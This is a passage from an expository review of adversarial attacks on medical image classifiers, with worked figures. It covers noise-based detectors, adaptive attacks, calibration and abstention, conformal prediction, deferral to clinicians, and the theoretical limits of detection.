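Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a detector that needs no second network. It works as follows:

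1. Run the classifier on the image and record the diagnostic probability.
2. Add weak Gaussian noise, a small random change to each pixel value, and run the classifier again. Do this eight times and take the median change in the probability.
3. Flag the image if the probability has moved towards the other diagnosis by more than a threshold θ.
4. Take the diagnosis towards which it moved as the true one.

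The suggested threshold is θ = 2 · std(t), where t is the changes that noise causes in the model's output for untouched images and std is their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.04, θ is 0.08. An X-ray then passes if noise raises its predicted probability of pneumonia from 0.30 to 0.34. If noise raises the probability to 0.75, the test flags the image and treats pneumonia as the true diagnosis.

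This is a direct answer to the question of which output in a conflicting pair is wrong. It is the one that noise overturns.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that noise disrupts the perturbation while barely changing the image. The noise that worked best overall had a standard deviation of 0.03, three times the strongest perturbation they used. But adding noise does not remove the perturbation. In the linear classifier, random noise barely changes the altered mole's score, so the test can work only because real networks are not linear.

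Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) had studied this effect in photographs in *The Odds are Odd*. They found that a perturbed image tends to sit in a narrow cone of misclassified images, surrounded by images that the network would classify correctly. Random noise tends to move the image out of the cone, so the scores shift back towards the original class.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska tried their test on children's chest X-rays (pneumonia or normal), brain MRI scans (tumour or healthy) and retinal photographs (any disease or healthy). They trained ResNet50V2, InceptionV3 and ViT-B16 on each dataset. They attacked all nine classifiers with the fast gradient sign method, PGD, BIM (a close relative of PGD) and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the diagnosis. The table gives the detection rate, averaged over the four attacks, with the false-positive rate in brackets.

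| Network | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 99.1% (2.5%) | 97.9% (2.2%) | 93.0% (4.3%) |
| InceptionV3 | 96.3% (3.7%) | 98.1% (1.8%) | 93.7% (4.4%) |
| ViT-B16 | 92.2% (4.0%) | 94.1% (2.2%) | 89.0% (2.3%) |

On average, the test detected 94.8% of perturbed images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of unaltered ones. Its lowest detection rate was 81.7%, for ResNet50V2 on retinal photographs altered by the fast gradient sign method. These are good figures for such a simple test, and the researchers report both rates, as Carlini and Wagner recommend.

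The test conditions favoured the detector. The researchers left out attacks that failed and images that the classifier had misdiagnosed before any attack. When they included all 624 chest X-rays for one network, the detection rate was 86.1%, although this figure is a little harsh because missing a failed attack does not harm the diagnosis. They also chose the noise strength that worked best for each classifier, and a weaker one for DeepFool, whereas a hospital would not know which attack to expect.

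A more serious problem is that the attacks stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed. This probably left most altered images close to the threshold between diagnoses, where the sigmoid is steep, so noise has a large effect on the probability. Suppose noise lowers an altered image's score by 2. If the score was 0.5, the probability falls from 0.62 to 0.18. If the score was 9, it falls only from 0.9999 to 0.9991, which the test would probably miss. The experiment probably included few images like the altered mole that Finlayson's network classified as malignant with 100% confidence.

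The fourth step, choosing the true diagnosis, has not really been tested. With only two diagnoses, noise can move the output away from one only by moving it towards the other, so there was no choice to make. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska leave tasks with more diagnoses to future work. Roth and colleagues tested this step on ten classes of photograph. After correction, their best network classified 92.7% of perturbed images correctly, compared with 96.0% of untouched ones. They needed an extra classifier because noise alone usually didn't make the original class the top prediction again.

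### What a flag means when perturbed images are rare

Suppose a hospital runs the noise test on 100,000 images, of which 1 in 1,000 is perturbed. The test flags 94.8% of the 100 perturbed images, or about 95. It also flags 3.0% of the 99,900 untouched images, or about 2,997. Only 95 of the 3,092 flagged images, about 3%, are perturbed. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

| Share of images perturbed | Perturbed images flagged | Untouched images flagged | Share of flags that are right |
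|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,480 | 2,700 | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 948 | 2,970 | 24% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 2,997 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 3,000 | 0.3% |

A better detection rate would hardly help. If 1 in 1,000 images were perturbed, a test that caught all of them but had a 3% false-positive rate would still be right in only 3.2% of its flags. For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. A hospital could achieve that by raising the threshold, but the test would then miss more attacks, and the paper does not report how many more.

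The test is more useful when it does not flag an image. Only about 5 of the roughly 96,900 unflagged images are perturbed, so the chance that an image is perturbed falls from 1 in 1,000 before the test to about 1 in 19,000 if it is not flagged.

False positives are a particular problem for the fourth step. In the experiment, the classifier had diagnosed every unperturbed image correctly. Automatically reversing each flagged diagnosis would correct 95 diagnoses of perturbed images but make 2,997 correct diagnoses wrong, or about 32 new errors for each one fixed. Reversal would reduce errors only if more than about 3% of images were perturbed. So at any plausible rate of perturbation, a flag is at most a reason for a doctor to look at the image.

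The rarity of attacks matters much less if the hospital has both images of a conflicting pair and knows that one is an altered copy of the other. If the test's errors on the two images are independent, it flags only the altered image in about 92% of pairs (0.948 × 0.97), only the original in about 0.2%, and both or neither in the rest. The noise test could often settle a conflict like the one over the mole if its detection rate held up for such confident errors and the original diagnosis was correct, though a hospital that has the original has little need of a detector.

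### Attackers who know about the detector

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska list "the inability to craft an adaptive attack", meaning one designed to account for the detector, among their method's strengths. They did not try such an attack, and all four that they used were standard methods aimed only at the classifier. Elsewhere, they make the weaker claim that an attack that survives noise is difficult to create.

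There is good reason to doubt even that. The method of Roth and colleagues, which the paper does not cite, rests on the same idea. On CIFAR-10 it detected 99.1% of ordinary attacks, with 0.2% false positives. When they simulated an attacker who knew about the test, the detection rate fell to 71.4%, with 4.5% false positives. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) later attacked the same detector in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Their attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detection rate was 0%.

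Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences, some of them detectors. Nearly all the designers had tested their defence against an informed attacker, but every defence was weaker than reported. A second detector that relied partly on noise also dropped to a 0% detection rate. The designers of twelve of the defences confirmed the results.

In an earlier round of tests with similar results, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors they studied. Six performed significantly worse than their designers had believed, even when the attacker was unaware of them. Detectors that used a second network did worst, perhaps because the same image change can fool both networks. The dropout detector performed best. It caught 95% of ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, but only about 2% of attacks by someone who knew about it. Evading it required changes about five times as large, but these were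 still invisible.

None of these experiments used medical images, which might have been an exception because their perturbations stand out so clearly. Yao and colleagues tested medical images using attacks designed to keep the activations looking normal. The attacker knew the classifier but not which detector the hospital used. The table gives the results for retinal photographs attacked with PGD, with each pixel value changing by at most one brightness level. The detection rates are for a detector that also rejects 10% of untouched images.

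| Detector | AUROC, ordinary → disguised | Detection rate, ordinary → disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.99 → 0.73 | 98.6% → 13.2% |
| Neighbour distances | 1.00 → 0.73 | 98.6% → 35.5% |
| Second network on activations | 1.00 → 0.59 | 100% → 8.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 1.00 → 0.04 | 100% → 0% |

The disguised attack still changed the diagnosis in 99.5% of cases. An AUROC of 0.04 means almost every perturbed image scored as more normal than an untouched one. A hospital could catch these images by flagging those that looked unusually normal, but an attacker could then switch back to an undisguised attack. Results for chest X-rays and brain CT scans were similar. The high detection rates in the 2019 study therefore seem to hold for a few standard attacks, but not for perturbed medical images in general. The 2019 study had warned that future attacks might produce activations indistinguishable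 from normal ones.

The best defence comes from some of the same researchers. In *Medical Aegis*, Yao, He and Zhou (2021) trained a detector against an attacker who was trying to evade it, a method similar to adversarial training for a classifier. The detector also uses activations from the network's early layers, which an attack can change much less than those from late layers. In one test, an attack raised the average activation by 7% in an early layer and by 481% in the last. Before classification, the system compresses each image slightly as a JPEG, which discards some of the fine detail that perturbations depend on. Against an attacker with full knowledge, the detector had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 alone and 0.99 to 1.00 with compression.

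Medical Aegis had much better results than the other detectors, and its design has a sensible rationale. But its designers did the testing themselves, and Tramèr and colleagues showed that such tests are often too weak. One of the thirteen defences they tested was quite similar to Medical Aegis, with a separate detector for each class trained against attacks. They write that they expected it to withstand their attacks. It remained partly effective, but the share of attacked images that one version handled correctly fell from 30% to 11%. Medical Aegis may do better on medical images, and the best way to find out would be an independent attempt to break it.

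A later proof shows that detecting perturbed images is about as hard as classifying them correctly, which may be an underlying reason for these failures. Detectors can still be useful. Several of them would probably catch a dishonest clinician who runs a standard attack from the internet, and evading them would take more knowledge and effort. But a manufacturer that reports a 95% detection rate against standard attacks has not shown that its product is safe from someone who studies it first.

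### Marking the unreliable parts of a scan

A network that reconstructs a scan from raw measurements produces an image rather than a diagnosis, and most of that image may be fine, so a warning is more useful if it marks the doubtful areas. *Interval Neural Networks as Instability Detectors for Image Reconstructions* (Macdonald, März and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that does this by computing a lower and an upper bound for every pixel as well as its value. Pixels with wider intervals are less reliable.

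To get these bounds, the researchers take a trained network and replace some of its weights with ranges. They then train the ranges to make the following loss small, added up over all pixels:

max(x − u, 0)² + max(l − x, 0)² + β · (u − l)

Here x is the pixel's true value, and l and u are the lower and upper bounds. The first two terms penalise an interval that misses the true value, and the last penalises width, so the network cannot avoid the first two penalties simply by making every interval very wide. If the true value is 0.50, an interval from 0.45 to 0.52 is penalised only for its width, while an interval from 0.40 to 0.47 gets an extra penalty of 0.03², or 0.0009, for missing the true value.

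Macdonald and colleagues compared interval networks with two other ways of estimating uncertainty. One measures how much the picture varies under dropout, and the other trains the network to estimate its own variance. They tested all three on removing noise from photographs and on reconstructing CT scans with some viewing angles missing. In one experiment, a computed perturbation created a false patch in the picture. In the other, the input contained something absent from the training data, such as the outline of a dove in a CT scan. The table shows the correlation between the change in estimated uncertainty and the affected area, where 1 is a perfect match.

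| Method | Photographs, perturbation | Photographs, unfamiliar noise | CT, perturbation | CT, dove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval network | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Dropout | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Estimated variance | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

Interval networks did best in three of the four experiments, but a correlation of 0.56 is moderate, and all the CT test images came from one patient. The researchers also measured the change in uncertainty between the original and altered inputs, which requires the original, and a hospital would not have it. They set no threshold and reported no false-positive rate. Their attacker ignored the intervals, and the history of other detectors suggests that an attacker who took them into account would do better.

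In the dove experiment, the researchers compared the uncertainty with the position of the dove, not with where the reconstruction was wrong. A wide interval may therefore mark something unfamiliar that the network has reconstructed correctly. This could still help a radiologist, since a rare tumour is also unfamiliar, but it does not show that the image is wrong or which diagnosis is right.

### Tampering and error

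Most detectors look for signs of tampering, but a patient needs to know whether the diagnosis is wrong. Whether a detector flags an untouched image has little to do with whether the diagnosis is wrong. The full results for chest X-rays in the noise-test paper allow a rough check. ResNet50V2 diagnosed 557 of the 624 untouched X-rays correctly, and the test flagged an average of 16.9 of these, or 3.0%. Across all 624, it flagged 18.5. If the threshold was the same for both counts, the test flagged about 1.6 of the 67 misdiagnosed X-rays, or 2.4%.

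On this small sample, an untouched X-ray with a wrong diagnosis was no more likely to raise a flag than one with a correct diagnosis. At these rates, the classifier would misdiagnose about 10,700 of 100,000 untouched X-rays, and the noise test would flag about 250 of them. A doctor who took the absence of a flag as a sign that the diagnosis was right would be misled, although missing these errors isn't a fault in a detector meant to find tampering.

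The test did flag uncertain cases more often. Among the correctly diagnosed X-rays, it flagged 1.8% of those with a probability within 0.2 of the right answer and about 7% of the less certain ones. But a hospital can already identify uncertain cases from the diagnostic probability, without adding noise.

Even a perfect tampering detector could not always identify the wrong output in a conflicting pair, because a perturbation can happen to correct a missed melanoma. The detector would correctly flag the altered copy, but if noise then moved the output back towards "benign", the fourth step of the noise test would restore the original error. The main results of the noise test contain no such cases.

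## Confidence scores, abstention and review by clinicians

A detector built to find tampering misses most ordinary mistakes. The classifier's uncertainty is a more direct warning, since a clinic could accept the confident diagnoses and pass the rest to a doctor. This works only if uncertainty tends to be higher for wrong diagnoses than for right ones. It usually is on ordinary images, but a computed perturbation can remove or reverse the difference.

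### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it diagnoses 1,000 lesions with 90% confidence. If 900 of the diagnoses are right, it is calibrated at that level, and if only 800 are right, it is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

The expected calibration error (ECE) averages this gap over a test set. Researchers sort the diagnoses into bins by confidence and calculate

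ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

where n_b is the number of diagnoses in bin b and N is the total. If 600 of 1,000 diagnoses have 95% confidence and are right 92% of the time, and the other 400 have 70% confidence and are right 60% of the time, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.058.

A program's confidence scores can be well calibrated without showing which diagnoses are wrong. If 30% of a clinic's lesions are malignant, a program that gives every lesion a 30% probability of malignancy calls them all benign with 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. Its expected calibration error is zero, but its confidence cannot be used to pick out the errors because it is the same for every lesion. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) call a wrong diagnosis with high confidence a silent failure, and note that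 a perfectly calibrated classifier can still produce many of them.

### Top probability, ensembles and dropout

The simplest measure of confidence is the top probability, the one that the classifier gives to its chosen diagnosis. Another common measure is entropy,

H = −Σ_c p_c · ln(p_c)

where p_c is the probability of diagnosis c. Entropy is 0 when one diagnosis has all the probability and, with two diagnoses, reaches its maximum of 0.693 at 50% each. With only two diagnoses, entropy always falls as the top probability rises, so both measures rank lesions in the same order. With more diagnoses they can differ. *Uncertainty-Aware and Explainable Ensemble Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) accepts a diagnosis only if the top probability is at least 0.7 and the entropy is below 1.0. One of its examples is a lesion with a top probability of 0.553 and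 an entropy of 1.039, which the rule sends to an expert even though the diagnosis was right.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task, as in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). The networks' average gives the diagnosis, and their disagreement is a further sign of uncertainty. Suppose four networks all give one lesion a 0.5 probability of malignancy, but give another lesion probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Both averages are 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693. Subtracting the average of the networks' individual entropies from this value measures their disagreement. The individual entropies average 0.693 for the first lesion and 0.325 for the second, so the disagreement is 0 for the first and 0.368 for the second.

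Dropout gives a similar measure from a single network. The program runs the network several times with random units switched off and averages the outputs. *MelanomaNet* (2025) uses ten runs per image and flags a lesion for review if the entropy of the average exceeds 0.5. In a task with two diagnoses, this threshold would flag every lesion with an average probability between about 0.2 and 0.8 for either diagnosis. *MelanomaNet* treats disagreement between runs as a sign that the network has seen too few similar images, and the remaining uncertainty as a sign that the lesion itself is ambiguous, which more training data would not change.

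### Abstention and the risk-coverage curve

To judge whether any of these measures is useful, researchers rank the test images by confidence, remove the least confident ones and calculate the classifier's error rate on the rest. This error rate is called the risk, and the share of images that the classifier still diagnoses is called the coverage. A risk-coverage curve plots one against the other.

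Suppose a classifier diagnoses ten lesions and gets three wrong, the two least confident and the second most confident.

| Lesions the classifier keeps | Coverage | Errors among them | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |
| 8 | 80% | 1 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 1 | 50% |

Passing two lesions to a doctor more than halves the error rate on the remaining lesions. Passing on more raises that rate, because the classifier was right about the additional lesions and its confident error is still among those not passed on.

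The area under this curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. For these ten lesions, the AURC is 22%. If the three errors had been the three least confident diagnoses, the AURC would have been 6% with the same accuracy.

### Errors on ordinary medical images

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), Jaeger and colleagues criticized four separate fields for working on the same problem with different measures and baselines, and for ignoring many realistic causes of error. Bungert and colleagues then used the AURC to compare nine confidence measures on medical images. They tested each classifier on images like its training data, on images corrupted with blur, noise or altered brightness, and on images from sources or of disease types left out of training. The table gives the AURC for the plain top probability.

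| Task | Familiar images | Corrupted images | New source | New disease type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 49.3% |
| Chest X-rays | 15.3% | 18.6% | 23.1% | not tested |
| Lung nodules (CT) | 6.7% | 8.2% | not tested | 12.1% |

The skin result was much worse when the researchers trained the classifier without two kinds of keratosis, one benign and one malignant, and then tested it on those. The average risk was 49.3%, about what guessing would give, and the best of the nine measures only reduced it to 45.5%.

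No measure consistently beat the top probability. Dropout generally helped a little, for example reducing the AURC on familiar chest X-rays from 15.3% to 14.9%. For skin lesions, averaging over dropout runs gave the same figures as the plain top probability in all four conditions, which suggests that dropout hardly changed that network's output. Bungert and colleagues conclude that the systems they tested are not reliable enough for high-stakes medical use.

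The most detailed recent results in dermatology are more encouraging. Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, pooled 92,092 skin images from 18 sources in the ISIC Archive. They compared a plain classifier with five ways of estimating uncertainty, including dropout and ensembles. An ensemble of five networks was the best calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.013 for telling malignant from non-malignant lesions, compared with 0.035 for the plain classifier.

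The ensemble misclassified 7.4% of the roughly 5,920 test images, or about 438. When it abstained on the least certain 20%, its error rate on the rest fell to 2.5%. It would refer about 1,184 lesions to a doctor, including about 320 of those it had misclassified, and the other 118 errors would go through without a warning. The ensemble had diagnosed nearly three-quarters of the referred lesions correctly, but a clinic may well accept these extra reviews in return for avoiding so many errors.

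Running several methods side by side would probably add little. The same lesions tended to be difficult for all the methods, with correlations between their rankings of 0.54 to 0.91. Koole and colleagues grouped the lesions by how many of the other four methods had misdiagnosed them. Uncertainty rose with the number of failures but dropped again for lesions that all four had got wrong. The methods shared these confident errors, so a clinic could not find them by looking for disagreement.

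One possible cause is that the networks learned a shortcut, treating a measuring mark beside a lesion as a sign that the lesion is harmless. Nearly all the non-malignant lesions with very low uncertainty had such a mark, although Koole and colleagues noticed this by eye and did not measure its effect. A doctor who measures a lesion probably has some reason to worry about it, so a network that relies on this shortcut could classify a melanoma as non-malignant with high confidence.

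The background of a photograph also mattered. Every method had its lowest accuracy and highest uncertainty on photographs from one Australian hospital, which had a white background where those from the other sources had a black one. The high uncertainty was a correct warning here. But *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that subtle differences in how a hospital takes its images can also reduce accuracy without being detected by methods that measure distance from the training data.

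Koole and colleagues left 3,289 lesions without a clear diagnosis out of training and the main test, so the error rates would be higher in a clinic that sees such cases. All the methods gave these lesions higher uncertainty scores, which is reassuring. The test set had almost no malignant lesions on the darkest skin. The researchers did not ask doctors to review the cases that the methods flagged.

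### Uncertainty under attack

Abstaining when the top probability is low would not have caught the wrong diagnoses in the 2018 white-box attack on skin images, because the classifier was almost completely confident in them. Researchers hoped that disagreement between several predictions for the same image would be a more reliable warning. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith, 2018) found this disagreement a promising signal but also identified ways in which dropout fails to provide it. Outside medicine, *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) reports that two attacks, projected gradient descent and the fast gradient sign method, made a landmine classifier give wrong answers but also considerably raised its uncertainty under dropout.

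Those attacks targeted only the classification. An attacker who knows that a clinic uses an ensemble of M networks can climb their average loss,

L = (1/M) · Σ_m L_m

so that each step pushes all the networks towards the same wrong diagnosis. If the attack succeeds against all of them, they agree and the warning disappears. The experiments in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) confirm that perturbations aimed at an uncertainty measure can easily manipulate it. Ensembles turned out to be the easiest to fool and dropout the hardest, which is awkward for a clinic because ensembles did best on ordinary skin images.

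*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes a 2021 attack by Galil and El-Yaniv that lowers a classifier's confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones, without changing the diagnosis. The attack worked against confidence scores based on the top probability, ensembles and dropout. In a clinic, it could keep doctors from reviewing a melanoma that the classifier had missed, or send them many harmless moles to review. A search for nearly identical images with different diagnoses would not detect the attack, because the diagnosis stays the same.

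After adversarial training, confidence scores remain partly useful under attack. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports results for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of everyday photographs. A random correct answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one 87% of the time on unaltered photographs and 78% of the time under a 100-step PGD attack that did not target the confidence scores. But the attack reduced accuracy from 85% to 54% and raised the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC, where lower is better) from 3.4% to 23.6%. Abstention would therefore remove some of the errors under attack but leave many.

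### Conformal prediction sets

All these measures are rules of thumb, with no guarantee attached. Conformal prediction provides one. Instead of a single diagnosis, the software returns a set of possible diagnoses, and the true one is in the set at least, say, 90% of the time. A simple version works like this:

1. Collect calibration cases, which are images with known diagnoses that played no part in training.
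2. For each one, record the probability that the classifier gave to the true diagnosis.
3. Choose a threshold q so that about 10% of these probabilities fall below it.
4. For a new image, include every diagnosis with a probability of at least q.

Suppose there are 99 calibration lesions and the tenth-lowest probability, q, is 0.15. If a new lesion has a 70% probability of being melanoma and a 30% probability of being a mole, its set contains both diagnoses, and a doctor has to decide. If the probabilities are 95% and 5%, the set contains only melanoma.

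The guarantee, as Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, state it, is

P( y ∈ C(x) ) ≥ 1 − α

where y is the true diagnosis, C(x) is the set for image x and α is the accepted failure rate, here 10%. It holds for any classifier, however poor, as long as the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases. This means that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new lesion's probability for its true diagnosis is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and the set misses the truth only if the rank is among the lowest ten.

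A computed perturbation breaks this assumption because the attacker alters only the new image and chooses the change that lowers the probability of the true diagnosis. The image's rank is no longer random, since the attack pushes it to the bottom. The altered mole from 2018 had a probability of practically zero for "benign", so its set would contain only "malignant". This is worse than having no set, because a set with one diagnosis looks certain. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) reports that invisible perturbations can drastically reduce how often the sets contain the true answer. An attacker could also make the sets too large to be useful, as *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes.

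Ordinary differences between hospitals also break the assumption. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in lymph-node tissue from three hospitals. The guarantee held for new images from those hospitals but failed for images from two others until the researchers recalibrated on 1,000 of the new hospitals' images. Recalibration cannot restore the guarantee against an attacker in this way, because the attacker can then choose a new perturbation. However, Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that calibrating on perturbed images keeps the failure rate near its target over a range of attack strengths. A hospital that can limit the attack's strength therefore gets some protection.

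A stricter remedy is to include in the set every diagnosis that could reach the threshold under some perturbation within the bound. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) does this with software that computes limits on how far any allowed perturbation can move the network's output. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) explains why this works. If the set for the original image contained the true diagnosis, the enlarged set for the altered image must contain it too, because the original is within the bound of the altered image.

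For the same reason, this remedy cannot show which of two conflicting diagnoses is right. The original mole image and its altered copy are within the bound of each other, so the enlarged set for each contains both "benign" and "malignant". These sets are correct, but they amount to an abstention on both images.

Even without an attacker, the guarantee holds only on average over all patients. On a dataset of seven kinds of skin lesion, Mehrtens and colleagues found that the sets contained the correct diagnosis more often than guaranteed for ordinary moles and less often for melanomas. With two possible diagnoses, a system could also meet a 90% guarantee by naming both for 90% of patients and giving a single wrong diagnosis to the other 10%.

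### Passing cases to clinicians

Abstention helps a patient only if the doctor does better than the software on the cases it hands over. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) built this comparison into CoDoC, a system described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* and later in *Nature Medicine*. CoDoC uses the confidence score from an existing diagnostic program to decide whether to use the program's diagnosis or a clinician's. It learns this rule from past cases with a known outcome, such as a biopsy result. For each level of the score, it estimates how often the program and the clinicians were right, and it defers to a clinician where the clinicians do better.

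The researchers simulated this on past mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. In normal practice, two readers examine each mammogram, and a further reader may settle disagreements. Deferring to this process only where the rule required it raised specificity from 96.1% to 96.9%, with sensitivity at least as good. The average number of human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. (The paper's summary describes the improvement as 25% fewer false positives, but the rounded specificities give about 20%.)

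For tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, deferring some cases to radiologists improved the results of three out of five commercial programs. To find out whether a better deferral rule could have helped the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues trained the deferral system on the test cases themselves, but this brought almost no improvement. Those two programs were already much more accurate than the radiologists, and their confidence scores did not identify the cases where a radiologist would have been right instead.

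CoDoC's rule uses only the score, so it treats an altered image with a score near 100% like any other image with that score. If the program was nearly always right at that level in the past, the rule accepts its output. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, showed that adding an estimate of uncertainty makes deferral more efficient. When checking chest X-rays for fluid around the lungs, their system deferred 36% of the images, compared with 69% for a similar system without the estimate, at the same level of performance. But this improvement applies only to ordinary images, because an attacker can also manipulate uncertainty estimates.

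A breast screening trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 has since tested a related system on patients. Radiologists did not read mammograms that the software rated as low risk. According to the abstract on cancer.fr, their workload fell by 63.6% and the number of cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but the number of women called back for more tests also rose by 14.8%. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that only the standard process found 24 of the 252 cancers. The software had rated 11 of those 24 as low risk, so no radiologist in the AI process saw them. Those 11 were silent failures, although the AI process also found 54 cancers that the standard one missed.

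In the Swedish MASAI trial, the software's risk score was used to choose whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, according to Lund University. This design is safer against a confident error because a radiologist always looks at the image. The trial included 105,915 women, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screening rounds with the software and 1.76 without it. In November 2026, England launched a larger trial, with nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

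These trials are much better evidence about clinical practice than laboratory tests on stored images. But none was designed to test perturbed images or conflicting pairs, so they show only that deferral can work when nobody is trying to defeat it.

### Radiologists and altered mammograms

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested whether radiologists can recognise altered images. They trained generative networks, which produce realistic pictures, to insert signs of cancer into healthy mammograms and remove them from cancerous ones. They then ran a breast cancer classifier on the original and altered images. Of the 363 mammograms the classifier had diagnosed correctly, 251 (69.1%) received the opposite diagnosis after alteration. Removing signs of cancer reversed the diagnosis in 42 of 44 cases, and inserting them reversed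 it in 209 of 319.

Unlike the perturbation in the mole example, these changes alter the visible signs of disease. If an altered image shows no cancer, a classifier that labels it cancer-free has labeled the image correctly, even though the patient has cancer. The classifier's AUROC was 0.82 on the real mammograms and 0.94 on the altered ones when the researchers counted the faked diagnosis as correct. The experiment is therefore evidence more about forged images than about unstable networks.

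Five breast imaging specialists then judged whether each of 436 mammograms, half of them altered, was real. Afterwards, they studied 100 pairs of real and altered images and judged another 440 mammograms. The table shows the share of images that each reader identified correctly before and after this training.

| Reader's experience | Altered images, before → after | Real images, before → after |
|---|---|---|
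| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Less than 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

Before training, the five radiologists recognised between 29% and 71% of the altered images. Training clearly helped only the one with 12 years' experience. The one with 13 years' experience recognised more altered images afterwards but accepted fewer than half of the real ones, which suggests that this reader had become more suspicious rather than better at telling them apart. Five readers are too few to conclude much about radiologists in general, but a hospital probably could not rely on radiologists to catch altered images.

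The readers did not have to make a diagnosis, which is the more important task for a conflicting pair. A dermatologist sees the same mole in the altered image as in the original. If she correctly judges it benign, she has identified "malignant" as the wrong output, whether or not she suspects that anybody altered the image. Zhou and colleagues similarly think an expert may easily catch invisible noise, because the wrong diagnosis does not match what the image shows. But if a tumour has been removed from a mammogram, a radiologist who misses the alteration may also miss the cancer, and one who spots it still needs a new mammogram to make a diagnosis.

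*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* has a more suitable design. Ten radiologists diagnosed the same 720 breast examinations, each with a different amount of blur, so the researchers could measure how blur affected the diagnosis itself. A similar study with computed perturbations would show directly how often doctors can settle a conflict between two outputs.

Doctors should ideally make their diagnosis before they see the software's. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* warns that showing AI results to radiologists can bias them without their noticing. In the British GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the routine readers of each mammogram could not see the AI's result. If they decided not to call a woman back but the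 AI's result disagreed, two or three senior readers reviewed the mammogram with the suspicious areas marked. A clinic could also use this procedure when two software outputs conflict.

Dermatologists also misjudge lesions by eye. If they were as accurate on lesions with conflicting outputs as they were in the pooled studies of melanoma, they would choose the wrong output in more than one case in five. Doctors usually biopsy a mole that still looks doubtful. A biopsy examines the tissue itself, so it does not depend on the photograph. But it leaves a wound, and most of the lesions biopsied in the PROVE-AI study were not melanomas.

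## Proofs that detecting perturbed images is about as hard as classifying them

So far, attackers have evaded nearly every detector when they knew about it, but these failures do not prove that a good detector is impossible. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that any detector that handles every perturbation up to size ε can be turned into a classifier that resists every perturbation up to ε/2. The proof gives an explicit method for doing this, but it is far too slow to run on real images. Researchers have struggled for years to build stable classifiers, so they should expect a detector that good to be about as hard to build.

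### Errors with and without rejection

The theorem compares two error rates. Let x be an unaltered image, y its true diagnosis, and d(x, x̂) the distance between x and an altered image x̂. The robust risk of a classifier f is the share of images for which at least one perturbation within the bound leads to a wrong diagnosis:

R_ε(f) = P( f(x̂) ≠ y for some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε )

The unaltered image is one of the possible x̂, so ordinary misdiagnoses count too.

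Tramèr treats a detector as a classifier with one extra output, ⊥, which means "rejected". Its robust risk with rejection is

R_ε^rej(f) = P( f(x) ≠ y, or f(x̂) is neither y nor ⊥ for some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε )

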